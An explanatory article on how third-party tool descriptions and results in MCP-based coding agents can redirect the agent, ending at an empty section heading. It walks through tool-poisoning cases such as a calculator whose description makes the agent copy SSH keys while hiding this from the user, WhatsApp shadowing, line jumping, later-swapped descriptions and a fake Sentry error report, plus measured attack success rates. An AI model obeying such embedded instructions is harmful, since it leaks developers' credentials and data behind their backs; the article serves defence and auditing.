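# Security of third-party tool descriptions and tool registration in AI coding agents

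## How coding agents find, register and use outside tools

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools for a developer. Some tools are built into the agent. Others come from third parties, such as the company behind an issue tracker or a volunteer who has published a database connector. Each third-party tool comes with a description, which the model relies on to know what the tool does and how to call it. Whoever writes the description can therefore try to steer the agent, which often has access to the developer's passwords, source code and command line.

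A developer might ask a coding agent to fix the bug in ticket ENG-4521 of the team's issue tracker. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, has a nearly identical example about adding a feature. The ticket is stored on the tracker's servers, so the agent needs a connector to read it. That connector now most likely uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call outside tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that applications and tools could work together without custom code for each pairing.

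The standard spread fast. When Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, it counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits (SDKs) that programmers use to build MCP software. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a figure of over 400 million, while the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release post gave close to half a billion, though the two may not count the same kits. By late November the number had passed 700 million, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026), a news report of Anthropic's announcement that also mentions more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude. Downloads are a poor proxy for users because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly. Calls are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after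 the protocol, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that call volume from ChatGPT users in August 2026 was 98 times January's, but it gives no base figure.

### From the server to the model

Three parties take part in fixing the bug. The MCP server is the program that offers the tracker's tools. The client is the application the developer uses, which connects to servers and passes their metadata to the model. The model receives text from the client and returns text to it, and it has no line of its own to the server. (In the protocol's stricter vocabulary the application is the "host", and it creates one "client" inside itself for each server. Developers mostly use "client" for the whole application, and nothing about the security of tool descriptions turns on the difference.)

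First the client connects. Under the current revision of the specification there is no opening handshake: each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client that wants to know more about a server beforehand can send an optional request named `server/discover`. Then it sends `tools/list`, and the server returns its catalogue. An entry for the issue tracker might look like this:

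```json
{
  "name": "get_issue",
  "description": "Fetch one issue with its comments. Use this before changing code for a reported bug.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "issue_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Issue number, for example ENG-4521"
      }
    },
    "required": ["issue_id"]
  }
}
```

A tool's metadata consists of its name, its description and its input schema, which lists and explains the parameters. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) also allows a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations", which are hints about the tool's behaviour.

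The second sentence of that description is honest and useful, and it is also an instruction to the model. The Model Context Protocol's architecture guide defines the description field as an explanation of what a tool does and when to use it. The tools page recommends that some tools' descriptions also state how long the server keeps stored data, so that the model can take this into account. Because legitimate descriptions contain so much guidance for the model, a filter that rejected every description containing an instruction would also reject most of the legitimate ones.

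Next, the client merges the tool lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model. In the simplest design, it copies every definition into the context, the text the model receives as input, at the start of the session. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 notes that a server with a hundred tools takes up room in the context before the user has asked anything, and that models choose tools less well from longer lists. Some clients therefore load less at the start. Claude Code, by default, gives the model a search tool for looking up the tools it needs from a list of names. The model then receives fewer descriptions, and receives them later, but it still reads the provider's text before it calls a tool.

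The model reads the developer's request and the tool definitions, picks `get_issue`, and sets `issue_id` to "ENG-4521". It outputs this choice as structured text, which the client intercepts. The client identifies which server provides the tool and sends it a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server returns the text of the ticket and its comments, which the client adds to the context. The model reads this text, opens the relevant source file with one of the agent's built-in tools, and starts working on the bug.

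So text from outside has entered the context twice, as the tool's description and as the ticket's content. The tracker's supplier wrote the description, but anyone who can file a bug report could have written the ticket.

### Why a model may obey either text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments into which software cuts text). Before each step, software builds this sequence by joining the agent maker's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's request, and whatever the tools have returned so far. Markers separate these pieces, and AI companies train their models to give the user's words more weight than text from tools. But this is a learned tendency, so it can fail like any other learned behaviour.

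Databases had a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would run it. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the engine never treats the data as a command. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, which must interpret a tool's description and the user's request through the same mechanism.

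Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user, exploits this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns of the risk for servers that fetch external content, as in the hostile ticket example. Security researchers call the attack tool poisoning when the injected text is in the tool metadata. It can then work as soon as the client puts the description into the context, even if no one calls the tool.

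### Where a server runs and who registers it

An MCP server can run on the developer's own machine or remotely. The client starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output, one JSON message per line, according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026). The subprocess ordinarily has the same rights as the developer's account, so it can read the same files and reach the same networks unless a sandbox restricts it. A remote server runs on someone else's machines, and the client sends it HTTP requests.

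A remote server's code cannot open files on the developer's laptop, so in that respect remote servers are safer than local ones. But their tool descriptions go into the same context as those from other servers, and the agent that reads them can open files. A remote operator can also change the descriptions at any time, without the developer installing an update. A local server's descriptions normally change only when its software does, but this offers less protection if the launch command fetches a fresh copy of a package from the internet or the program downloads its descriptions when it starts.

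Registration means adding a server to a client so that its tools become available to the model. It leaves behind a launch configuration, a file entry that tells the client which command to run or which address to contact. There are four common routes, and they differ in who writes that entry. Claude Code has all of them:

| Route | How the server gets in | Where the approval lies |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer runs a command that writes the entry, by default for the current project only | In running the command |
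| Repository | A file named `.mcp.json` arrives with the project's code | Claude Code holds the server as pending until the developer approves it |
| Plugin | An add-on package bundles the server, which starts once the plugin is on | In enabling the plugin |
| Administrator | An organisation supplies the server through managed settings or a managed file | With the administrator |

Anthropic's quickstart guide says a developer using the first route can register a server for all of their projects or share it with teammates through the project file. If they share it, their personal choice reaches teammates by the second route. Administrators can also use their route to close the other three. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, if an organisation deploys a file named `managed-mcp.json`, users cannot add their own servers and plugins cannot bring any in. Administrators who want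 looser restrictions can use allowlists and denylists.

Claude Code does not connect to a server that is pending approval, so it has not yet requested the server's tools when the developer decides. The developer can judge the launch configuration, which gives a name and either a command or an address. Someone who approves the server that provides `get_issue` has therefore agreed to run a program or contact a website, but has not necessarily seen the tool descriptions it will send to the model.

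Many clients ask for approval a second time before the model uses a tool, and show the tool's name and arguments. This approval covers one action, or one kind of action if the developer ticks "don't ask again". It gives the developer a good chance to catch a strange argument. But if one tool's description has already led the model to do something with a different tool, the prompt will be about that other tool and may look routine.

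### When the list changes

The specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and a server can declare that it will announce changes. The announcement, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, contains no details of what changed or why. The client responds by sending `tools/list` again, as the SDK documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* shows, and replaces the old definitions with the new ones.

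This notice is unreliable as a warning. Clients receive it only if they subscribe, and the architecture guide describes delivery as "best effort" and advises clients to also ask for the list at intervals. A more serious problem is that the server sends the notice, and a dishonest operator has no reason to draw attention to an altered description. The client therefore has to check for itself whether the text still matches what the user approved. In the flow that the guide lays out, the application refreshes its registry as soon as the notice arrives and passes the update to the model without first showing the new text to the developer.

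The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, replaced that of 25 November 2025. Its main change to this exchange was to make the protocol stateless. Previously, a client first sent an `initialize` request, received a session number and attached that number to every later request, as the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate shows. Now each request stands alone, and any copy of the server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers have set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next revision.

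Operators wanted this because it makes large services easier to run, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes contains a few items that also bear on security:

- A server must no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next. It may still vary the list according to the caller's authorisation. A reviewer who fetches the list with the same rights as a developer should therefore get the same list, at least from a server that keeps to the rules.
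- Lists now carry a lifetime in milliseconds, and clients may reuse a stored copy until it runs out. The specification's example uses five minutes. Caching means that the text the model reads and the text the server currently offers can differ for innocent reasons. Claude Code has an optional cache that goes further, loading a tool list saved in an earlier session and connecting to the server only when the model first calls one of its tools.
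- Remote requests name the method and the tool in their HTTP headers. A company's gateway can block calls to a particular tool without reading the message body. The descriptions, though, travel in the body of the reply, and a gateway that looks only at headers will never see them.
- An input schema may use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, so it can be a good deal more elaborate than the one-parameter example above. That gives a reviewer more to read.

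Older servers will remain in use for a while. Clients that support both generations first send `server/discover` to identify the server's generation, and fall back to the old handshake if the server does not respond in the new format. An auditor should note which revision each server uses, because the rule against varying the tool list by connection is new.

### Consent, and what the protocol cannot enforce

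The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification, in its draft for the July revision, states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it. It classes tools as arbitrary code execution and treats descriptions of tool behaviour, including annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The revision from the previous November contains the same principles (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

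Their wording and use of capitals weaken them. Technical standards of this kind give words such as MUST and SHOULD a fixed meaning, and the overview page applies that meaning only when the words are in capitals. The "must" in the sentence on consent is in lower case. Where the specification does use capitals, it uses the milder word: there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show which tools the model can see and ask for confirmation. SHOULD permits an exception for a good reason. The wording on the human in the loop dates from the first Model Context Protocol (2024) revision and has not changed in two years, although almost everything else has.

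The tools page also recommends security measures for clients. They should ask before sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them to avoid leaking private data, check results before passing them to the model, set time limits and keep a log. These measures are sensible, but nearly all of them concern the call and its result. The list doesn't include showing the user the full description or asking again after the description changes. The closest the page comes to a hard rule is that clients MUST treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted, but it doesn't say how a client should decide which servers to trust.

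The MCP specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves implementors to build consent into their applications. This limit seems hard to avoid, because the protocol governs messages between client and server, while consent happens between the client and the user, where no server can observe it. Two clients can therefore exchange identical messages with the same issue tracker even if one asks the developer before every call and the other never asks.

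## How a tool description can redirect an agent

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which gave tool poisoning its name, describes an April 2025 experiment in which a coding agent handed over a private key while adding two numbers. The company, which builds security tools for agents, wrote an MCP server with a tool called `add` and registered it in Cursor, a popular coding agent. What the client showed its user before the call mattered a great deal.

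### The calculator

The tool takes two numbers and a third parameter, `sidenote`, which accepts any text and isn't needed for addition. The description opens with an accurate line about adding numbers, followed by a longer passage meant for the model. The researchers used this passage to tell the model to first read Cursor's MCP configuration file and copy its contents into `sidenote`, falsely claiming that the tool would otherwise fail. This file often contains credentials for the developer's other MCP servers. They asked for the developer's private SSH key (a file that proves the developer's identity to other machines) in the same way. They also told the model to explain how addition works while it read the files, and not to mention the reading.

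The developer then asks the agent for a sum:

| Step | User sees | Client sees | Model sees | Server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | A tool for adding numbers | The full definition | The full definition | A request for its tool list |
| Request | Their own words | The user's words | The user's words, together with the definition | Nothing |
| Reading the files | An explanation of addition | The agent's requests to read two files | The contents of both files | Nothing |
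| Approval | A dialog with a summary of the call | All three arguments | The call it has written | Nothing |
| Execution | The sum | The sum | The sum | Two numbers and the contents of both files |

The client had the tool description, the file reads and the third argument, which were all a developer would have needed to spot the theft. Cursor asked for confirmation before running `add`, but the dialog summarised the call, and even its expanded view left out the key. The developer therefore approved what looked like simple addition, and because the answer was correct, had no reason to check further.

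A local server could usually have opened both files itself. An attacker gains more from a poisoned description when the server is remote or a sandbox blocks its access to the files, because the agent can still read them and pass their contents to the server as a tool argument. The attack also leaves very little for a reviewer to find in the server's code; Invariant's function, for example, only adds the two numbers.

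In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven clients in November 2025, using a plain text file in place of the key. In Cursor, the agent again read both files and passed on their contents. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, it refused. In Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow, the protection was partial. Huang and colleagues attribute the three refusals to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who switched models in the same client might get a different result.

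Poisoned descriptions tend to share a structure. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025), a benchmark of tool poisoning built on 45 real MCP servers, identifies three parts: a trigger (when to act), an action and a plausible reason. In the calculator example, the trigger is the use of the tool, the action is copying the files, and the reason is the warning that the tool will not work otherwise. A reviewer can look for the same parts in any description. The reason often reveals the poisoning, because a legitimate calculator's description would not need to justify access to a private key.

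### Forms of tool poisoning

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) sorts attacks through MCP into 25 classes. A reviewer can use far fewer by grouping attacks by what the hostile text changes. These groups overlap, and one description may combine several kinds of attack.

A direct instruction, like the one in the calculator's description, is the plainest way to redirect an agent. It changes what the agent does before or after using the tool, and theft is only one possible aim. Huang and colleagues also tested a maintenance tool whose description contained an instruction to download and run a "validation" script before changing any settings.

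Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, and they often name neighbouring tools. Shaikh and Montaruli found public servers whose descriptions send the model to a more suitable tool on the same server. A command or another tool's name is therefore not proof of an attack. A more useful test is whether the instruction serves the tool's stated purpose. A calculator has no reason to access configuration files, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for telling the model to hide something from the user. Because attackers can also make text hard for people to see or read, a reviewer should inspect the raw definition.

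A quick trial of a tool may not expose a malicious instruction in its description. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which the model forwards the conversation to the attacker only after the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". Anyone who reads the tool's description can see this condition before it is triggered.

An attacker can also put the instruction in the explanation of a parameter. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, a tool's description affects the model while it plans, and a parameter's explanation affects it while it fills in the arguments. In the issue tracker's definition, the explanation of `issue_id` gives "ENG-4521" as an example of the value's format. A poisoned explanation would direct the model to fetch the value from somewhere the developer never mentioned. A reviewer who reads only the main description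 will miss this, so the input schema needs the same attention. A required free-text field with a vague name is worth questioning if the tool has no obvious need for it, even if its explanation seems harmless.

In shadowing, a poisoned tool's metadata changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this in Cursor. The agent had access to two servers: a trusted one that could list WhatsApp chats and send messages, and an attacker's server that offered a fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained an instruction that whenever the agent sent a WhatsApp message, it should replace the recipient with the attacker's number, described as a relay, and add the chats it had listed earlier. The agent followed the instruction and sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

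The agent sent the data through WhatsApp, using the trusted server. It didn't need to call the attacker's server, so sandboxing that server would not have prevented this. A reviewer could notice that a trivia tool comes with rules about messaging, but only by reading the definitions from every connected server, since the WhatsApp server's own definitions contained nothing wrong.

In the WhatsApp case, the agent altered a call the user had requested. A poisoned tool that never runs can also lead the agent to misuse a trusted tool in a call nobody requested. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tool presented as a security check, whose description requires the model to read the developer's SSH key before any file operation. When the developer asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with the trusted file tool.

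Wang and colleagues designed every attack in their benchmark so that the agent uses a trusted tool to carry out the harmful action. Calls to familiar tools look less suspicious and get around permissions that might stop a new tool. The benchmark counts an attack as a failure if the agent calls the poisoned tool instead. A server can therefore be malicious even if the log shows no calls to it. Better signs of an attack are a description that sets a rule for "any" operation of some kind and a logged file read that the task did not require.

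Some tool descriptions claim unauthorized priority over other tools. Huang and colleagues tested a logging tool whose description gave its server the highest priority and required the model to run the tool before any tool from another server. Its parameters included the name of the tool about to run and the user's words that had led to the call, which would give the attacker a running record of the developer's work. Cursor's agent followed the instruction, while four of the other six clients blocked the attack and two gave partial protection. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* has a similar example, in which the description presents the tool as a compliance requirement and a mandatory first step.

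A reviewer can treat any such claim as a warning sign, because one server's author has no say over how a developer's agent ranks the others. The capital letters and urgent wording that often come with the claim add little to the risk. When Wang and colleagues added an "important" tag to their poisoned descriptions, the average attack success rate rose by only 2.0%, and a command to ignore earlier instructions raised it by only 2.6%, so a calmly worded description can be nearly as dangerous.

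A wrong argument in an otherwise expected call is probably the hardest form to catch at approval. In Invariant Labs' second experiment with the calculator, the tool's description included a claim that it had a side effect on a trusted email tool. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The change appeared in the log only in the call's arguments. Wrong arguments were the most successful of the three forms that Wang and colleagues compared, and they suspect this is because the call itself still matches the user's request.

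A developer who checks only which tool is about to run will approve a call whose values have been rerouted by a tool description. The developer also needs to check the values themselves, such as the recipient of a message or the repository that will receive the code. The warning sign in a description is a rule that reroutes values, usually with a mention of a proxy or secure relay.

The hostile text may not exist yet when the developer approves the tool. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker's server first gave a one-line description of a random-fact tool, then switched to the poisoned version on its second launch. According to Invariant Labs, some clients at the time showed users the initial description but did not notify them when it changed. An attacker could also serve the poisoned version only for a short period or only to particular users, so a colleague who fetched the definition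 a day later might find it clean. Because an initial review cannot detect later changes, finding them requires comparing the current text with a saved copy of what the user approved.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported this weakness to the maintainers of the MCP SDK, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that protection should come from the client application reviewing tool calls, not from a notification that the attacker controls. Their point about the notification is reasonable, but their answer makes protection depend mostly on the approval of individual calls.

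### Why approving calls comes late

The security company Trail of Bits uses the term "line jumping" for attacks that take effect before anyone calls a tool. Its example is a tool that supposedly describes the developer's workstation. The tool's description contains a false statement that the operating system requires a certain prefix on every shell command. The prefix actually gives every user on the machine read and write access to the developer's home directory. The model does not have to call this tool. Because it has read the description, it adds the prefix to the next command it runs with another tool. Models did this in the clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop.

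The developer can therefore refuse a call only after the model has read the description and proposed the call.

A tool description can also bypass the separation between servers. A client keeps a separate connection to each server so that one cannot communicate with another. But the model reads text from all of them, and it can carry out one server's instruction with another server's tool.

Late approval can still stop harm, because a tool description does nothing until the agent acts on it. To steal a file, the agent has to read it and then send it somewhere, and the client can pause either action for approval. In the calculator attack, the developer could in principle have stopped the theft when the agent tried to read the files or when it called `add`. That would have required a client that showed the arguments in full, the patience to read them, and enough knowledge to see what was wrong.

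All three can be missing. Cursor's dialog hid the key. In the WhatsApp demonstration, it showed an unfamiliar phone number and what seemed to be a short greeting, while the stolen chats were out of view to the right. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop's dialog contained every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long value. Trail of Bits reports that many coding agents let developers turn off approval for commands. It also notes that people tend to consult an assistant about things at the limits of their expertise, where they are least likely to recognise a harmful addition to a command.

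Shaikh and Montaruli observe that one framework's confirmation feature checks the action but not where it came from. Even a complete dialog tells the developer only that the agent wants to read a configuration file, which coding agents often do for good reasons, and not that a calculator's description prompted it. It helps to ask what in the task requires the call, since adding numbers, for example, doesn't require reading a configuration file.

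Requiring approval for tool calls may not prevent some harm. Trail of Bits describes how a poisoned description could lead the model to write code with subtle security flaws, or to leave warnings out of its summary of a system's alerts. The developer would approve the flawed code as an edit to the file they wanted edited, and the incomplete summary may not involve a tool call they could question. Approval works best against actions that stand out from the task, such as sending data to an unknown address.

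### When the hostile text arrives in a result

A developer can review every definition and still lose credentials if the hostile text comes in a tool's result. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* lists the steps of the attack:

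1. The attacker finds the project's DSN, a key with which software sends error reports to Sentry. Sentry documents it as safe to publish, and it often sits in the code of public web pages.
2. With that key the attacker sends a fake error report, which includes a command laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on how to fix the error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
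4. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, takes the command for genuine advice and runs it with the developer's privileges.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) adds that the agents ran attacker-controlled software packages, which put cloud keys, GitHub tokens and git credentials within reach. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet was testing its own attack, and it sells protection against such attacks. It also counted 2,388 organisations with a usable public key. These organisations could receive a fake report, but many of them may have no agent that would act on one.

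The Next Web reports that telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop them. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix it at the root, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string from the demonstration. Its position is understandable, because real error reports are full of code and odd text, so Sentry has no dependable way to tell a hostile report from a genuine one.

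The hostile text in the calculator attack came from whoever ran the server, while in the Sentry attack it came from a stranger who had only a public key. Sentry's server was honest, and the attack did not require changing its tool definitions. Any text that outsiders can write carries the same risk, including tickets in an issue tracker. The programmer Simon Willison describes the general danger as mixing tools that can act on the user's behalf with exposure to untrusted input, and both attacks fit that description.

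A poisoned description can also be in the context from the start of the session and affect tasks unrelated to its tool, whereas the fake error report reaches the model only after the agent has called Sentry's tool. By then, though, the developer has asked for a fix and the agent is looking for something to run.

Tool definitions and tool results call for different checks. A reviewer can read a definition before anyone relies on it and keep a copy to compare with later versions. Results are new each time, so nobody can approve them in advance, but the client can filter them before passing them to the model or restrict what the agent may do after reading them. The client can also require approval of the agent's next action in both cases.

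Hostile text that works in a tool result may fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took injected text from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of attacks through tool results, and put it into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, the attack success rate was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for text written for descriptions. The InjecAgent text contained an action but no trigger, so the model had no cue to carry it out.

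Invariant Labs put its hostile text in a WhatsApp message instead of a tool description, and the agent read it when it listed the user's chats. The wording from the poisoned description did not work at first, but the agent leaked the user's contacts after the researchers adapted the text to the format of the chat list. They found this attack slightly harder than the one that used a tool description.

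The two groups offer conflicting explanations, and neither tested its own. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less weight than descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues suppose that a result is more prominent because it is the latest text the model has read. Either way, an auditor who has tested an agent with poisoned descriptions still has to test it with poisoned results.

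Tenet describes its attack as invisible to every security control. But Pinggy, a software vendor, reports second-hand on its blog that in most of the tests where the attack failed, the agent had asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, this confirmation step prevented some of the harm, but only because those agents happened to have it switched on.

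## Listing the data and systems an agent can reach

Models, filters and approval prompts all sometimes miss attacks. The harm from a missed attack depends on what the agent can read and change at the time, which a developer can list beforehand. Developers should make this list before choosing defences, because restricting the shell does little to protect a key that another program on the same laptop can read.

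### Two paths to harm

A third-party server can do harm as a program or through the text it supplies.

Microsoft's guide *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* warns that local MCP servers can run arbitrary code on the developer's machine. A malicious server can read an SSH key and send it over the network without involving the model, so the agent's log shows no suspicious call and a more careful model would not prevent the theft. Only restricting the server process itself helps, for example by running it in a sandbox or under a separate user account.

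Poisoned metadata works only by influencing the model. Through the model, an attacker can reach whatever is already in the context and anything the agent's tools can read, change or send. The attack may be stopped if the model refuses or the client blocks the call. The operator of a remote server can reach the developer's files only in this way.

An agent and a local server's own code can each reach things the other does not. A rule that forbids the agent's tools to open `.env`, a file where projects often keep secrets, does not apply to the server's code. The model has the whole conversation as input, but the server's code can access it only if the client passes it along or saves it to disk.

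### Taking the inventory

The following steps cover one session. A colleague who uses the same client with different servers needs a separate list.

1. Write down where the tools run, under which user account, in which folder and in which permission mode. As Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* points out, access and credentials apply where the tools run, which may be a laptop, a remote host or the cloud.
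2. List every program the client starts, including MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session), and mark which of them a sandbox covers. The project's `.mcp.json` covers only one route of registration, and Anthropic notes that claude.ai connectors can add servers too.
3. List every tool the model can call, with what it can read, change and send. Include the tools that the current task doesn't need.
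4. Go through the holdings in the table below and fill in both paths.
5. Mark where outsiders' text can enter and where data can leave.
6. Compare the list with the running session. In VS Code, `/sandbox policy` shows the restrictions in force for a Copilot session. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run a single command under its sandbox, so a developer can try to list the `~/.ssh` folder and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime, which wraps the whole agent, starts even if its default settings file is missing, so a clean start proves little.

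| Holding | Malicious local server | Poisoned metadata | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished source code | Reads and edits the files | File tool or shell | Whether other projects are within reach |
| Environment variables | Those the client passes to it | Shell | Which ones contain secrets |
| SSH keys | Reads the files | File tool or shell | Which machines accept them |
| Cloud and package-registry tokens | Reads the files | File tool or shell | Whether they work in production or can publish packages |
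| Shell history | Reads the file | File tool or shell | Whether anyone has typed a password into a command |
| Earlier conversation | Only if it can find a saved copy | Already in the context | What the developer pasted and the agent read |
| Other connected servers | Only if it can find their logins | Calls their tools | What each login permits |
| Command line | Runs its own commands | Shell | Which commands run without a prompt |
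| Network | Connects directly | Shell, web tools and remote servers | Which addresses are open |
| Rights to push code | Uses saved Git credentials | Shell or a code-hosting server | Which branches accept a push |

An MCP server's login can permit far more than the server's task requires. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, to which users granted blanket access. Its tools could then read and write to a user's private and public repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository.

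Approval prompts do not limit what an action can access once it is approved. In Claude Code's manual mode, the file tools prompt the developer before they go outside the project folder, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the account can. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always prompts for approval before calling an MCP tool whose annotations mark it as destructive. The server's author writes those annotations, so a tool without that mark may still be destructive.

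For each credential, it also helps to record whether an attacker could copy it or only use it. Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential for its cloud sessions on its own servers, and a proxy adds it to the agent's traffic. The sandbox in Copilot's command-line client similarly gives programs a placeholder instead of the real GitHub token, as GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains. An attacker can't copy a credential protected this way, but a hijacked agent can still push code with it.

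### Laptop, container and CI runner

A laptop usually has the widest mix of holdings, since it accumulates keys, history and logins from every project its owner has worked on. The documented defaults of current clients protect different parts of it:

| Set-up | Files | Network | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop, with its shell sandbox on | Commands can read almost the whole computer and write to the working folder | Asks before each new domain | File tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox |
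| Codex on a laptop | Commands can write only to the workspace, where `.git` is read-only | Off | The sandbox applies to commands the model generates |
| Copilot's command-line client, with its sandbox on | Programs can write to the working folder and the repository's `.git` folder | Open to the internet | Programs can read developer tools' settings, including registry tokens |
| Claude Code's example development container | The project is writable | A firewall blocks unapproved addresses | The agent can read whatever the developer mounts |
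| Copilot's cloud agent on a GitHub Actions runner | The agent can change the repository's code | An allowlist covers common package sources | The firewall does not cover MCP servers or setup steps |

The first row applies only after a developer or administrator has turned on the sandbox. Even then, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that commands can read `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` by default, and that they inherit any credentials in the environment. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Microsoft similarly cautions that turning on the sandbox in VS Code leaves outbound connections open.

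A container can hide the rest of the laptop from both a malicious server and a misled agent, provided both run inside it. How much it hides depends on its configuration, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. If a developer mounts the home folder for convenience, the server and agent can again read the keys stored there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's own credentials.

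A continuous-integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds and tests code changes. It normally has no personal shell history or SSH keys, but it may hold tokens for deploying software or publishing packages, and nobody is present to answer an approval prompt. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex reduces the risk of exposing secrets by making them available during setup and removing them before the agent starts.

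GitHub applies its cloud agent's firewall only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. The firewall would therefore apply if a poisoned tool description led the agent to send data by shell command, but not if a malicious server's own code sent it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and that automated workflows wait until someone with write access approves them, which matters because attacks through pull requests can otherwise reach a runner's secrets.

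### What hijacked agents did in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an early large measurement of which of these data and systems a hijacked agent will target. It tested the mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The study placed the hostile text in coding-rule files rather than in tool metadata. Developers download these files to give an agent advice on style and structure.

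The researchers wrote 314 hostile instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each test, a script opened a real codebase with one instruction in its rule file, asked the agent to refactor the code, and logged the commands it ran. The researchers set both clients to run commands without asking. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command matching the hostile instruction, even if the command did not achieve its full effect. In a sample checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole action.

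With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five codebases. On one codebase tested with several clients and models, it ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic choice. The averages by category, for Cursor's automatic choice, were as follows (some instructions count in more than one category):

| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Average success rate |
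|---|---|---|
| Initial access to a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery of files, accounts and settings | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact, such as destroying data | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control from outside | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection of data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution of the attacker's code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | 113 | 67.6% |
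| Persistence, or keeping access | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration, or sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The credential tests are the most useful for an inventory. On one codebase, Cursor with automatic model selection followed all 12 instructions that targeted credentials in files, shell history or private keys. When told to find cloud credentials, it searched the whole disk and then narrowed the search to the home folders, so keeping a key in an unusual place is poor protection. The wording of the developer's request also made little difference. In a smaller trial with five different requests, 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded for each.

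These rates are a poor estimate of how often a poisoned tool description would work today, because agents expect to find instructions in a rule file, the models are old, and the researchers ran each test only once. Their list of targets is less outdated than the rates.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) restates the same group's 2025 results and adds repositories, shared "skills" (packaged instructions for agents) and connected services to the list of places where hostile text can hide. It also collects vulnerabilities that others had disclosed, including one in which hostile text in a source file could make Copilot edit a settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. The client's own settings therefore belong in the inventory, along with the keys. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing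 its settings files, and Codex's default sandbox makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only.

### The lethal trifecta and its limits

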